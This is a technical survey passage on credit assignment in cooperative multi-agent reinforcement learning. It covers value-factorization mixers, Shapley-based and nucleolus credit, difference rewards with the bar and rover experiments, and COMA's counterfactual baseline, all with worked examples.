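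*NA²Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023), a newer mixer, builds $Q_{tot}$ from one function of each agent's utility and one function of each pair's utilities. Liu, Zhu and Chen interpret these terms as the contributions of agents and pairs. In one StarCraft scene, the agent luring enemies away had a high contribution of 1.089, which fits its importance to the plan. But over 32 battles with each of ten trained models, agent 2, which had that role, mostly had negative contributions. They suggest that luring enemies got it killed early, and dead units have low utilities. Training also doesn't determine how a value is divided between single and pair terms, since a function of two utilities can depend on only one of them.

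Xu and colleagues' QCoFr avoids a separate function for every group of agents. Its mixer uses continued fractions. Xu and colleagues expand these into powers and products of the utilities, and treat the coefficient of $Q_1Q_2$ as the interaction between agents 1 and 2. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities changes these coefficients. If we add 10 to agent 1's utilities, the mixer has to replace the term $Q_1Q_2$ with $Q_1Q_2 - 10Q_2$ to give the same joint value. Agent 2's own term, $Q_2$, then has a coefficient of −10, although the team has not changed.

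### The Shapley value

The best case for meaningful per-agent values comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns among its members. It starts from more information than the shared reward: a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the agents, which says what that subset would earn without the others. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

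where $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents. The bracket is what agent $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The weights make the sum an average over all the orders in which the agents could join.

To compute the Shapley value for the running game, let A stand for absence. An empty team then earns 0, either agent alone earns 1, and both together earn 8. If agent 1 joins first, it adds 1 and agent 2 adds 7. If agent 2 joins first, it adds 1 and agent 1 adds 7. Each agent's average over the two orders is $(1+7)/2 = 4$, and the two shares add up to 8. If agent 1 could earn 3 alone instead of 1, the shares would be 5 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2.

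Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, list four fairness axioms that together single out this rule:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- **Nullity:** a member that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two members that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Additivity:** if we add two payoff functions together, each member's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

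These axioms rule out offsets. Shares of 14 and −6 also add up to 8, but they violate symmetry. An idle agent gets exactly zero, and we can compare any two agents' shares. If training could turn utilities into Shapley values, they would measure much of what people hope they measure.

### SHAQ

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, set out to do this. They replace $v(S)$ with the highest expected return that a coalition could achieve from the current state, and they define each agent's Markov Shapley value as its average contribution to these returns. A second version also depends on the agent's action, and SHAQ uses it as the agent's utility. The training error is

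$$r + \gamma \sum_i \max_b Q_i(h_i',b) - \sum_i \delta_i\,Q_i(h_i,a_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ took its highest-utility action and a learned number otherwise. With every $\delta_i$ fixed at 1, this is VDN.

The theory makes strong assumptions. Every coalition must have a non-negative reward, although the training data contain only the whole team's reward. Two separate coalitions must earn at least as much together as apart. An agent's best policy must be the same whichever coalition it joins. This is doubtful in a battle, where a soldier might do best to retreat when alone and attack when in a group.

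A further condition relates each agent's value to the team's:

$$Q_i = w_i\,Q_{team} - b_i, \qquad w_i > 0,\quad b_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \frac{b_i}{w_i} = 0.$$

The $b_i$ are meant to let an idle agent have a value of zero while the team's value is positive. But the $b_i$ are non-negative and sum to zero, so each must be zero. Each agent's value is then a positive fraction of the team's, so it can be zero only when the team's value is zero.

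For the best actions, Wang, Gu and colleagues set each fraction to $1/n$, so all agents get equal credit. In the running game this matches the Shapley value, but only because the two agents are interchangeable. When agent 1 can earn 3 alone, the Shapley shares are 5 and 3, and if agent 2 had no effect, they would be 8 and 0. SHAQ's rule gives 4 and 4 in both cases. Wang, Gu and colleagues note that the equal split is only one solution of their equations, and they do not explain why training should tend towards it. At the best joint action, every $\delta_i$ is 1, so the loss compares the plain sum of the utilities with the target, as in VDN, and 14 and −6 would fit as well as 4 and 4.

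Their evidence for the credits comes from single scenes of trained teams. In a predator-prey task, two agents capturing a prey had values of 4.29 and 4.06, two that were beside a prey but chose other actions had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. On a StarCraft map with three soldiers on each side, an agent that was out of range and facing away from the enemy had 0.84, the lowest value on its team. The table summarises their comparison with other methods.

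| Scene | SHAQ | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, best actions | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, best actions | Nearly equal | Unequal | Lowest for the agent luring enemies | Lowest for the agent luring enemies |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, many random actions, one agent leaves the fight | Near zero for that agent | Near zero for that agent, low for the two fighting | Highest for that agent | No clear pattern |

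The comparison is good evidence that QMIX's utilities are a poor guide to contribution, but weaker evidence for SHAQ. The researchers judged by eye who was contributing, and didn't replay a scene without an agent to see what the team would lose. A soldier that runs from the fight may be useless or may be luring enemies away, and a single picture may not show which. The nearly equal values don't prove much either, since VDN and the others also produced them on the simpler map. All of SHAQ's agents share one utility network, which could by itself make similar agents' values similar.

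### Other axioms, other shares

Anyone who uses axioms to assign credit to each agent has to choose which axioms to use. Suppose three agents earn 6 if agent 1 acts and at least one of the other two helps, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value gives agent 1 a credit of 4 and the others 1 each. Agents 1 and 2 then get 5 between them, although they could earn 6 without agent 3.

The nucleolus, an alternative to the Shapley value from 1969, minimises such complaints. A coalition's excess is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive:

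$$e(S,x) = v(S) - \sum_{i\in S} x_i.$$

The nucleolus picks the shares $x$ that make the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In this game, it gives 6 to agent 1 and nothing to the others, so no coalition could gain by leaving. Game theorists call the set of all such divisions the core, and the nucleolus lies in it whenever any such division exists. Wang, Gu and colleagues prove that their values lie in the core too, but their proof applies the condition on merging coalitions to overlapping coalitions. This is a stronger requirement than the one they state, and one that this game does not meet.

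A third rule, the Banzhaf index, averages what an agent adds to each coalition, weighting all coalitions equally. Its shares needn't add up to the total, but it satisfies the other three axioms.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | None of the four |
| Nucleolus | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Additivity |
| Banzhaf index | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | Efficiency |

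Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, bring the nucleolus into Q-learning. They want agents to split into small groups for different subtasks, and they penalise the largest excess during training. What each coalition could earn is unknown, so a second network estimates it from the state and the members' actions, with placeholders for the other agents' actions. The team's reward constrains only the sum of these estimates over the groups that the agents currently form, so what one group would earn alone is never observed. By the end of training, the method won over 90% of battles on the corridor map, while QMIX and SHAQ never exceeded 20%. These win rates support the training method but don't test whether the credits measure each agent's contribution.

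Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, skip coalition values and turn the axioms into training rules. They study teams that include some agents the algorithm doesn't control. To satisfy efficiency, they give agent $i$ the reward

$$r_i = r - \sum_{j\neq i}\bigl[V_j(s) - \gamma V_j(s')\bigr],$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s learned value and $s'$ the next state. They prove that enforcing efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a stronger form of additivity) recovers the Shapley value. They also test a Banzhaf version without efficiency, and it sometimes performs better.

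If we put this reward into the usual one-step error for agent $i$, we get

$$r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s) = r + \gamma\sum_j V_j(s') - \sum_j V_j(s).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so all agents get the same error, as in VDN. Offsets that cancel in the sums don't change this error. The reward rule therefore determines only the total, and the symmetry rule has to determine the shares. Symmetry can do that for interchangeable agents, but it can't determine how much more one agent contributes than another when they differ.

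### What the axioms leave to be measured

We can use the axioms to divide a total once we know what every coalition would earn, but not to find those earnings. In the running game, the payoff table gives the earnings when one or both agents play A, so the shares of 4 and 4 summarise real effects. SHAQ and the nucleolus method have no such table. For each estimate of $\delta_i$, SHAQ samples ten coalitions, averages their members' utilities and passes the result to a network, without ever running the smaller teams.

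If we ran smaller teams, at least in a simulator, we could base the shares on measured payoffs. Ten agents form 1,023 coalitions, which is manageable, but 27 agents form about 134 million, so we would have to sample. We would also have to decide what an absent agent does. Even then, the three-agent game has three sets of shares based on the same payoffs, and no further experiment could determine which is right. An experiment can establish that the team loses 6 without agent 1 and nothing without agent 2 alone. An axiom can fix the split, but adopting one is a decision about how to report such effects, so the split is still not a measured contribution.

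Rewarding agents with their fair share of credit can also create bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether a creator who can reach a result by several routes should receive credit that depends on the routes not taken. For example, a programmer might write a feature from scratch or build on someone else's library. Suppose one route is worth 0.1 to the community and relies only on the creator, while the other is worth 1 and relies entirely on a colleague's work. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and additivity gives the creator 0.1 for the first route and nothing for the second, so the creator has a reason to choose the less valuable route.

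Efficiency and additivity together provably make credit independent of the routes not taken, and a weaker form of additivity is enough. If symmetry and nullity also hold, the only possible rule is the Shapley value of the route actually used. Without additivity, a rule can encourage the better choice by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any route. The creator then gets 0.5 for the better route and 0.05 for the worse one, but the colleague also gets 0.05 for the worse route despite contributing nothing to it.

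## Difference rewards: replacing the shared reward with each agent's effect

A difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if one agent had acted differently and the other agents had acted as they did. This is a single comparison, whereas the Shapley value averages what an agent adds to every possible coalition. The idea comes from research in the late 1990s. VDN and its successors train on the shared reward and split the value they learn, but difference rewards give each agent its own reward before learning starts. An agent's learned values can then be expected returns of its own reward, though not of the team's.

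### How little of a shared reward depends on one agent

Suppose the team's reward is a sum of $n$ independent contributions, where $x_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s action and every contribution has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = n\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(x_i, r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

An agent's own action accounts for $1/n$ of the variance in the shared reward. In a team of 100, that is 1%, and the correlation between an agent's contribution and the reward is 0.1.

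This makes learning slow. Suppose each of the 100 agents has one action that adds 1 to the reward and another that subtracts 1, and all of them choose by coin flip. Agent 1's two actions differ by 2 on average, but its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. Agent 1 has to try each action about 200 times before the gap between the two averages is twice its standard error. In a team of two, it would need to try each action twice. The number of tries grows in proportion to the size of the team, even if teammates never change their behaviour.

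Credit assignment is therefore a problem of designing rewards. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which reward functions for individual agents will produce a high reward for the whole system if the agents are good at pursuing them. An agent's reward should rise when a change in its action helps the team, and it should not vary much for reasons unrelated to that agent.

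Besides being noisy, a shared reward can cause the "lazy agent" problem that Sunehag and colleagues describe, in which one agent learns something useful and a second then stops trying, because its exploration gets in the first one's way and lowers the team's reward. Their example is a two-player soccer team that earns a reward for each goal. Once one player has become the better scorer, the other's shots do worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. They saw the problem in a centralised learner that chose both agents' actions, and again in VDN. In one of their tasks, two agents fetch objects through a single narrow corridor, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. VDN agents with separate networks had the problem here, but agents that shared one network and received an identity number learned the task perfectly.

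In the soccer example, the shared reward gives the weaker player correct information. At that stage, the team scores fewer goals when this player shoots, so measuring the effect of its shots more precisely would discourage it just as much.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Write $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of agent $i$'s teammates and $c_i$ for a default action chosen in advance. The difference reward is

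$$D_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R\bigl(s,(c_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\bigr).$$

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The default can be a real action, or a stand-in for the agent's absence. A variant called the aristocrat utility subtracts an average over all the agent's actions, weighted by the probability $p_i(b)$ that the agent chooses each action $b$:

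$$AU_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b p_i(b)\,R\bigl(s,(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\bigr).$$

In the running game, the team earns 8 if both agents play B and 1 if only one does. With A as the default action, each agent's difference reward when both play B is therefore 7. The two rewards add up to 14, more than the 8 the team earned, because they overlap. Of the 8, each agent's B contributes 1 by itself, and the remaining 6 requires both agents to play B. The team would lose that 6 if either agent switched to A, so both difference rewards include it. The Shapley value splits the 6 evenly, which gives each agent 4.

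With B as the default, both agents would get 0 at (B,B), and an agent that switched to A would get −7. The level of a difference reward depends on the default, but the gap of 7 between the two actions doesn't. This resembles the offsets in VDN, except that the designer picks the default before training. Both terms of the difference reward are also rewards that the team can earn, so we could check the 7 by having the agents play (B,B) and (A,B).

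### Why the agent's interest matches the team's

Hold the state and the teammates' actions fixed, and compare two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$. The subtracted term is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$D_i(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})) - D_i(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})) = R(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})) - R(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})).$$

When an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's reward. A reward is aligned if an agent's change of action raises it exactly when that change raises the team's reward. (Wolpert and colleagues call this "factored", which is unrelated to value factorization.) The proof requires only that the subtracted term not depend on $a_i$, so we could subtract any other function of the state and the teammates' actions and the reward would still be aligned. The aristocrat utility is aligned for the same reason, as long as we hold the probabilities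 $p_i$ fixed.

If every agent has an aligned reward and none can improve its own by switching actions alone, then no single switch can improve the team's reward either. But the team may still be far from the best joint action. If the team's reward is 2 for (A,A), 1 for (A,B) or (B,A), and 8 for (B,B), a team at (A,A) loses 1 when either agent tries B alone. The difference reward for that attempt, with A as the default, is −1, so it keeps the team at (A,A) just as the shared reward does. The same is true for the soccer player who has stopped shooting.

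### What subtraction does to the noise

The shared reward is aligned too, since we can think of it as a difference reward with nothing subtracted. The case for subtracting something rests on learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action compared with its teammates' actions. If $g_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and actions vary continuously, it is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i/\partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i/\partial \mathbf{a}_{-i} \rVert}.$$

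Subtraction leaves the top of this fraction alone, by the argument just given. In the bottom, it replaces $\partial R(\mathbf{a})/\partial \mathbf{a}_{-i}$ with

$$\frac{\partial R(\mathbf{a})}{\partial \mathbf{a}_{-i}} - \frac{\partial R(c_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})}{\partial \mathbf{a}_{-i}}.$$

In a large team, replacing one agent's action usually barely changes how the reward responds to the other agents, so the two terms nearly cancel. When the reward is a sum of separate contributions, they cancel completely. Agent 1 in the team of 100 would then need to try each action only once instead of 200 times.

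In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert use a version of learnability that also works for separate actions. It divides the gap between the average rewards for two actions by the spread, which is the typical variation around those averages. The table applies it to single rounds of the running game, with agent 2 choosing by coin flip. Agent 1's action comes first in each pair, and the spread is the square root of the variance that agent 2 causes, averaged over agent 1's two actions.

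| Agent 1's reward | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) | Average gap, B over A | Spread | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Difference reward, default A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Difference reward, default B | −1 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Aristocrat utility, equal probabilities | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

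All four rewards have the same average gap, 4, and differ only in spread. VDN's utilities on coin-flip data also have a gap of 4. The improvement is small in this game because subtraction removes only what agent 2 adds regardless of what agent 1 does, and most of the payoff depends on both agents' actions. If the payoff for (B,B) were 2 instead of 8, all three subtracted versions would have a spread of zero.

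Tumer and Wolpert report that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any reward that subtracts a function of the teammates' actions. But it is awkward to use because it depends on the agent's own policy, which changes as the agent learns from it. If agent 1 comes to play B 95% of the time, its aristocrat utility at (B,B) falls from 3.5 to 0.35, even though the joint action and payoff are the same. COMA later used the same kind of average, with a learned function in place of the reward.

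### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, W. B. Arthur's puzzle about people who enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ guests adds $x e^{-x/6}$, multiplied by a weight for that night, to the team's reward. Before weighting, this contribution is highest with six guests, at about 2.21, and close to zero with fifty. Six guests on each of the seven nights would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total.

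Each agent keeps seven numbers, its estimates of the reward for each night. After each week it moves the estimate for the night it attended towards the reward it received. It chooses nights at random but favours those with high estimates, more strongly as time goes on. The researchers kept the learning settings the same and compared three rewards over 50 runs:

- the team's reward, summed over all seven nights;
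- an equal share of what the agent's own night contributed;
- the difference reward, with staying at home as the default.

They ran the comparison once with all the weight on a single night and once with all nights weighted equally. The last column gives the average reward in a typical example from week 2,000.

| Reward for each agent | Weeks to converge, one night counts | Weeks to converge, all nights equal | Team's reward at week 2,000, all nights equal |
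|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | About 250 | Just over 200 | 13.05 |
| Team's reward | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the night | Got worse over time | Got worse over time | 3.25 |

The team's reward eventually leads to the best outcome. Its 6.01 at week 2,000 is low because learning takes another 4,500 weeks. The researchers estimate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable. It also requires less information, since an agent can compute it from the attendance on its own night, while the team's reward depends on attendance on all seven. Learning from the team's reward slows further as agents are added. In tests with one valued night, the team's reward worked well for small groups but increasingly poorly for larger ones, while group size barely affected the difference reward.

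In the best arrangement with equal weights, six nights have six guests each and the other 132 agents all attend the seventh, which adds almost nothing to the total reward of $6 \times 2.207 = 13.24$. An agent on the crowded night has a difference reward of almost zero, because removing it would barely change that night's contribution. If it moved to one of the good nights, that night would have seven guests and contribute 2.180 instead of 2.207. The agent's difference reward would then be −0.027, so it stays on the crowded night.

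Equal shares give the same agent the opposite incentive. Its share is almost nothing on the crowded night and would be 0.311 on a night with seven guests. So it moves and gains 0.311, but the six guests already there lose 0.056 each, or 0.339 in total, and the team loses 0.027. An equal share is worth $e^{-x/6}$ on a night with $x$ guests, so every agent does best on the emptiest night, and agents keep moving until each night has 24 guests. That earns about 3.08, close to the 3.25 in the experiment. When only one night counts, every agent has a reason to attend it, and the crowding ruins the only night that can earn a reward.

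The equal shares add up to the team's reward, as the efficiency axiom requires, yet they produced the worst results. Adding up guarantees only that a change that raises every agent's reward also raises the team's. An agent deciding where to go considers only its own reward, not what the others lose. In the best arrangement, the difference rewards add up to only 1.2 of the team's 13.2, because 36 agents get 0.034 each and the rest get nothing. The sum is too small in the bar because the agents get in each other's way, whereas it was too large in the running game because they needed each other.

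### Choosing the default

Every default gives an aligned reward, but some leave more noise than others. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compared three defaults on new versions of the bar problem. The agent's choice was replaced with staying at home, with attending every night, or with an imaginary average in which one-seventh of the agent attends each night. The average was meant to approximate the aristocrat utility without using the agent's changing probabilities. When agents attended one night a week, the average led quickly to the best outcome, staying at home led to a fairly good one, and attending every night did poorly. When agents had to attend six nights out of seven, attending every night worked as well as the average because the two defaults are then nearly the same.

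Results on other tasks broadly agree, although no single choice did best on all of them. Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents a faulty measuring device and had the agents decide which devices to switch on to minimize the combined error. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, agents with the aristocrat utility did best. Agents with the team's reward struggled to learn and did worse than a simple search that changed the selection at random and kept improvements. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility beat that search by a factor of about twenty. Difference rewards with a fixed default gained no more from the extra devices than random choice did.

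Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, found a different ranking with simulated rovers that collect tokens on a grid. In one layout, most of the valuable tokens lay in one corner. When each of forty rovers was rewarded for the value of its own tokens, they all headed there and did worse than rovers moving at random. Using the team's reward was only slightly better. Rewards based on removing the rover and on a simplified aristocrat utility both worked very well, but using an average default came closest to the best possible result, and its lead over removal grew with 100 rovers. The simplification may explain why the aristocrat utility didn't do best. A rover with four moves has $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible paths over ten steps, so Tumer and Agogino averaged over only the latest move and treated all four moves as equally likely.

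### Where the counterfactual comes from

To calculate a difference reward, we need to know, for every agent, what the team would have earned in a situation that didn't happen. In the bar example, the formula provides this, but in most tasks someone has to run a simulator again. Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, reduced congestion in simulated air traffic by up to 45% compared with agents that received a global reward, and by up to 67% compared with a method then used in the industry. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, reports one extra simulator run for each agent, so a team of 27 would need 27 extra runs each time. Moghaddasi found with simulated wildfires that the approach is still worthwhile with modern learning algorithms where a simulator can be restored to an earlier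 moment.

If the formula for the team's reward is known, agents can also use it to explore. In ordinary training, an agent adapts to teammates that sometimes act at random, and it can come to depend on their random actions. In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) trained a team in which every agent made one choice in ten at random, then froze the policies. The team did best when about a tenth of the agents kept acting at random, and worse when none did. Difference rewards don't prevent this dependence, because the teammates' random actions affect both terms of the difference.

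HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, moved the exploration into the calculation. Under their method, CLEAN, every agent always takes its best current action, so the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains no random choices. Each agent then imagines a different action $b$ and learns from

$$C_i = R\bigl(s,(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\bigr) - R(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

They tested CLEAN on a task called the Gaussian squeeze. Each agent contributes a whole number, and the team's reward is $x e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $x$ is the total, so the agents have to reach a target together without overshooting. With 1,000 agents, CLEAN came close to the best possible result and scored five times as high as difference rewards.

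How much CLEAN helps depends on how much random actions lower the reward. In Colby and colleagues' version, $\mu$ is 200 and $\sigma$ is 400, so the reward peaks at about 312 when the total is 400. With 1,000 agents each choosing at random one time in ten, about 100 explore at any moment. If each can contribute from 0 to 9, these 100 add 450 on average. That exceeds the best total, but the reward at 450 is still about 305. If each can contribute from 0 to 14, they add 700, and the reward drops to about 147 even if everyone else contributes nothing. This fits the results, in which difference rewards reached about 96% of CLEAN's score with ten actions and fell well behind it with fifteen.

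CLEAN has its own weakness, because agents plan their changes in isolation. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 5 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. At (A,A), each agent calculates that switching to B would add 5. If both switch, they arrive at (B,B) and still earn 0, and each now calculates that switching to A would add 5. Colby and colleagues describe the same problem in large teams, where many agents may switch at once, each assuming that nobody else will.

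Often nobody knows the formula. In 2012, Proper and Tumer noted that difference rewards "remain difficult to compute in many domains", and used neural networks to model the team's reward in two air traffic problems. Colby and colleagues' agents make do with much less. Each agent $i$ keeps its own estimate $\hat G_i(a_i)$ of the team's reward as a function of its own action alone, and updates it whenever the team's reward arrives. It then learns from the difference between two entries in this table:

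$$\hat C_i = \hat G_i(b) - \hat G_i(c_i).$$

In a task like the one with faulty devices, this method beat both the team's reward and exact difference rewards for every team size from 100 to 5,000. In the Gaussian squeeze with 1,000 agents and ten actions, it reached 75% of exact CLEAN's score and 78% of the score for difference rewards. With fifteen actions it reached 94% of exact CLEAN's score, and with 25 or more it overtook exact CLEAN. Colby and colleagues think it did so because the agents' estimates differ, so fewer of them switch at the same time.

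These are good results for a method that needs so little information, but $\hat C_i$ is no longer an exact counterfactual. As in independent Q-learning, $\hat G_i(B)$ averages over the teammates' actions when agent $i$ played B. Against a coin-flipping teammate in the running game, the estimates for B and A would end up 4 apart whether the teammate has just played A or B, while the exact difference is 1 in one case and 7 in the other. Noise in the shared reward also makes the estimate noisy, especially early on. And since the agents never explore explicitly, $\hat G_i$ improves only for actions that the agent has at some point considered best.

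### Effects that come later

When an action's effects are delayed, an agent's reward has to account for what would have happened in the meantime. Tumer and Agogino illustrate this with two rovers and two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Rover 2 takes the 10 on the first step, but rover 1 was heading for the same square and would have taken it on the second. Rover 2's difference reward is +10 on the first step, because the team would have earned nothing then without it. On the second step it is −10, because without rover 2 the team would have earned the 10 then. The total is correctly 0, since the team would have collected that token anyway. If rover 2 had taken the other token, its total would have been 5, and the team would have earned 15 instead of 10. A rover rewarded for the value of the tokens it collected would have preferred the 10.

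Tumer and Agogino got these numbers without rerunning the simulation. They deleted rover 2's positions from the record and counted the tokens that the remaining positions would have collected. This assumes that rover 1 would have taken the same path without rover 2. In their proof of alignment, Wolpert and colleagues deal with this problem by replacing everything the agent's action influences, including its effects on other agents, with fixed values. In the bar problem, they could fix only the agent's own later choices, because agents there hardly affect one another.

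In other tasks that shortcut can fail badly. Suppose agent 1 opens a door, and agent 2 goes through it and collects a token worth 10. If we delete only agent 1's actions from the record, agent 2 still collects the token, so agent 1's difference reward is zero. If we run the episode again without agent 1, the door stays shut and the difference reward is 10. But rerunning a whole episode for each agent takes a lot of computation, and chance events may turn out differently the second time. Credit assignment is even harder if the team receives only one reward at the end. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as two coupled problems: learning when the important contributions happened and which agents made them.

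### When one agent alone changes nothing

Suppose the team reward in the running game is 8 for (B,B) and 0 otherwise. At (B,B), each agent's difference reward is 8 with A as the default, and the two add up to 16. At (A,A), if either agent switched to B alone, the team reward would still be 0, so each agent's difference reward is 0 for both actions. These values are correct, but they give neither agent a reason to try B, so removing the noise from the reward does not help here.

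*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) calls tasks tightly coupled if they give a reward only when a minimum number of agents act together. Relying on chance to find that reward becomes impractical as the number grows. If each agent independently tries B 2.5% of the time, five agents try it together about once in 100 million rounds.

*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving such agents a signal by adding imagined copies of an agent and measuring how the team's reward changes, whereas an ordinary difference reward removes the agent. Suppose agent 1 plays B while agent 2 plays A. One imagined copy of agent 1, also playing B, would raise the reward from 0 to 8. If agent 1 played A instead, a copy would change nothing, so agent 1 has a reason to prefer B. The same calculation favours B for agent 2, and once both play B, the ordinary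 difference reward of 8 is enough to keep them there.

Adding imagined copies requires a formula or a simulator that can handle agents that don't exist, and a copy is useful only if the missing partner could be another agent of the same kind. It also gives up alignment, so an agent can raise its own reward while lowering the team's. If a lone attempt at B lowered the team's reward by 2, agent 1's ordinary difference reward would be −2. Adding an imagined copy of agent 1 would change that to 8. This helps the team if agent 2 will soon learn to play B too. If agent 2 is unable to play B, agent 1 will keep trying it and the team will lose 2 in every round.

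## Counterfactual baselines in policy gradients

A difference reward needs a default action. The aristocrat utility averages over the agent's own actions instead, but it changes whenever the agent's policy does. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) avoids both problems by making the comparison in the learning rule instead of the reward. Its method, COMA, depends on a property of policy gradients that Q-learning doesn't have.

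### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Q-learning estimates values and then takes the action with the highest one. A policy-gradient method adjusts the action probabilities directly. Agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, usually a neural network with weights $\theta_i$, and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. For a single step, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

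$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\bigr],$$

where $G$ is the return after the action. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$, called the score, is the direction in which the weights have to move to make $a_i$ more likely. In longer tasks, the algorithm adds up one such term per step. The policies have to be random for this to work, although Amato notes that some deterministic joint policy is always among the best.

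The algorithm can only estimate this expectation from samples, and the samples are noisy. To reduce the noise, it can subtract a baseline $b$ from $G$. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action $a_i$ that the agent took, the subtraction has no effect on average:

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

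The first step uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and the second holds because the probabilities sum to one. The baseline may depend on the state, the agent's own policy, and the teammates' actions, because the agents choose independently given their histories.

In the running game, let agent 1 play B with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-q$ after B and $-q$ after A, so at $q = 0.5$ it is 0.5 or −0.5. The table shows how much one round would change $\theta$, before multiplying by the step size, if both agents choose their actions by flipping a fair coin. Agent 1's action comes first in each pair.

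| What multiplies the score | (A,A) | (A,B) | (B,A) | (B,B) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3.13 |
| Payoff minus its average, 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Payoff minus its average over agent 1's actions | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.56 |

All three versions have the same mean, but only the last pushes agent 1 towards B in every round. With the shared baseline of 2.5, agent 1 becomes less likely to play B after (B,A), because the team earned only 1, even though B was the right choice. The remaining variance in the last row comes from agent 2, whose action determines whether playing B is worth 1 or 7 more than playing A.

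### COMA

COMA trains two kinds of network. Each agent has an actor, the policy it will use during the task, which depends only on its own history. All the agents share a critic, which estimates the joint action-value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ from the full state and is needed only in training. The number that multiplies the score is agent $i$'s advantage:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(s,(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\bigr).$$

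The counterfactual advantage is the aristocrat utility with a learned return in place of the reward. Foerster and colleagues point out that the subtracted baseline contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average, so it no longer matters that this utility changes with the agent's policy.

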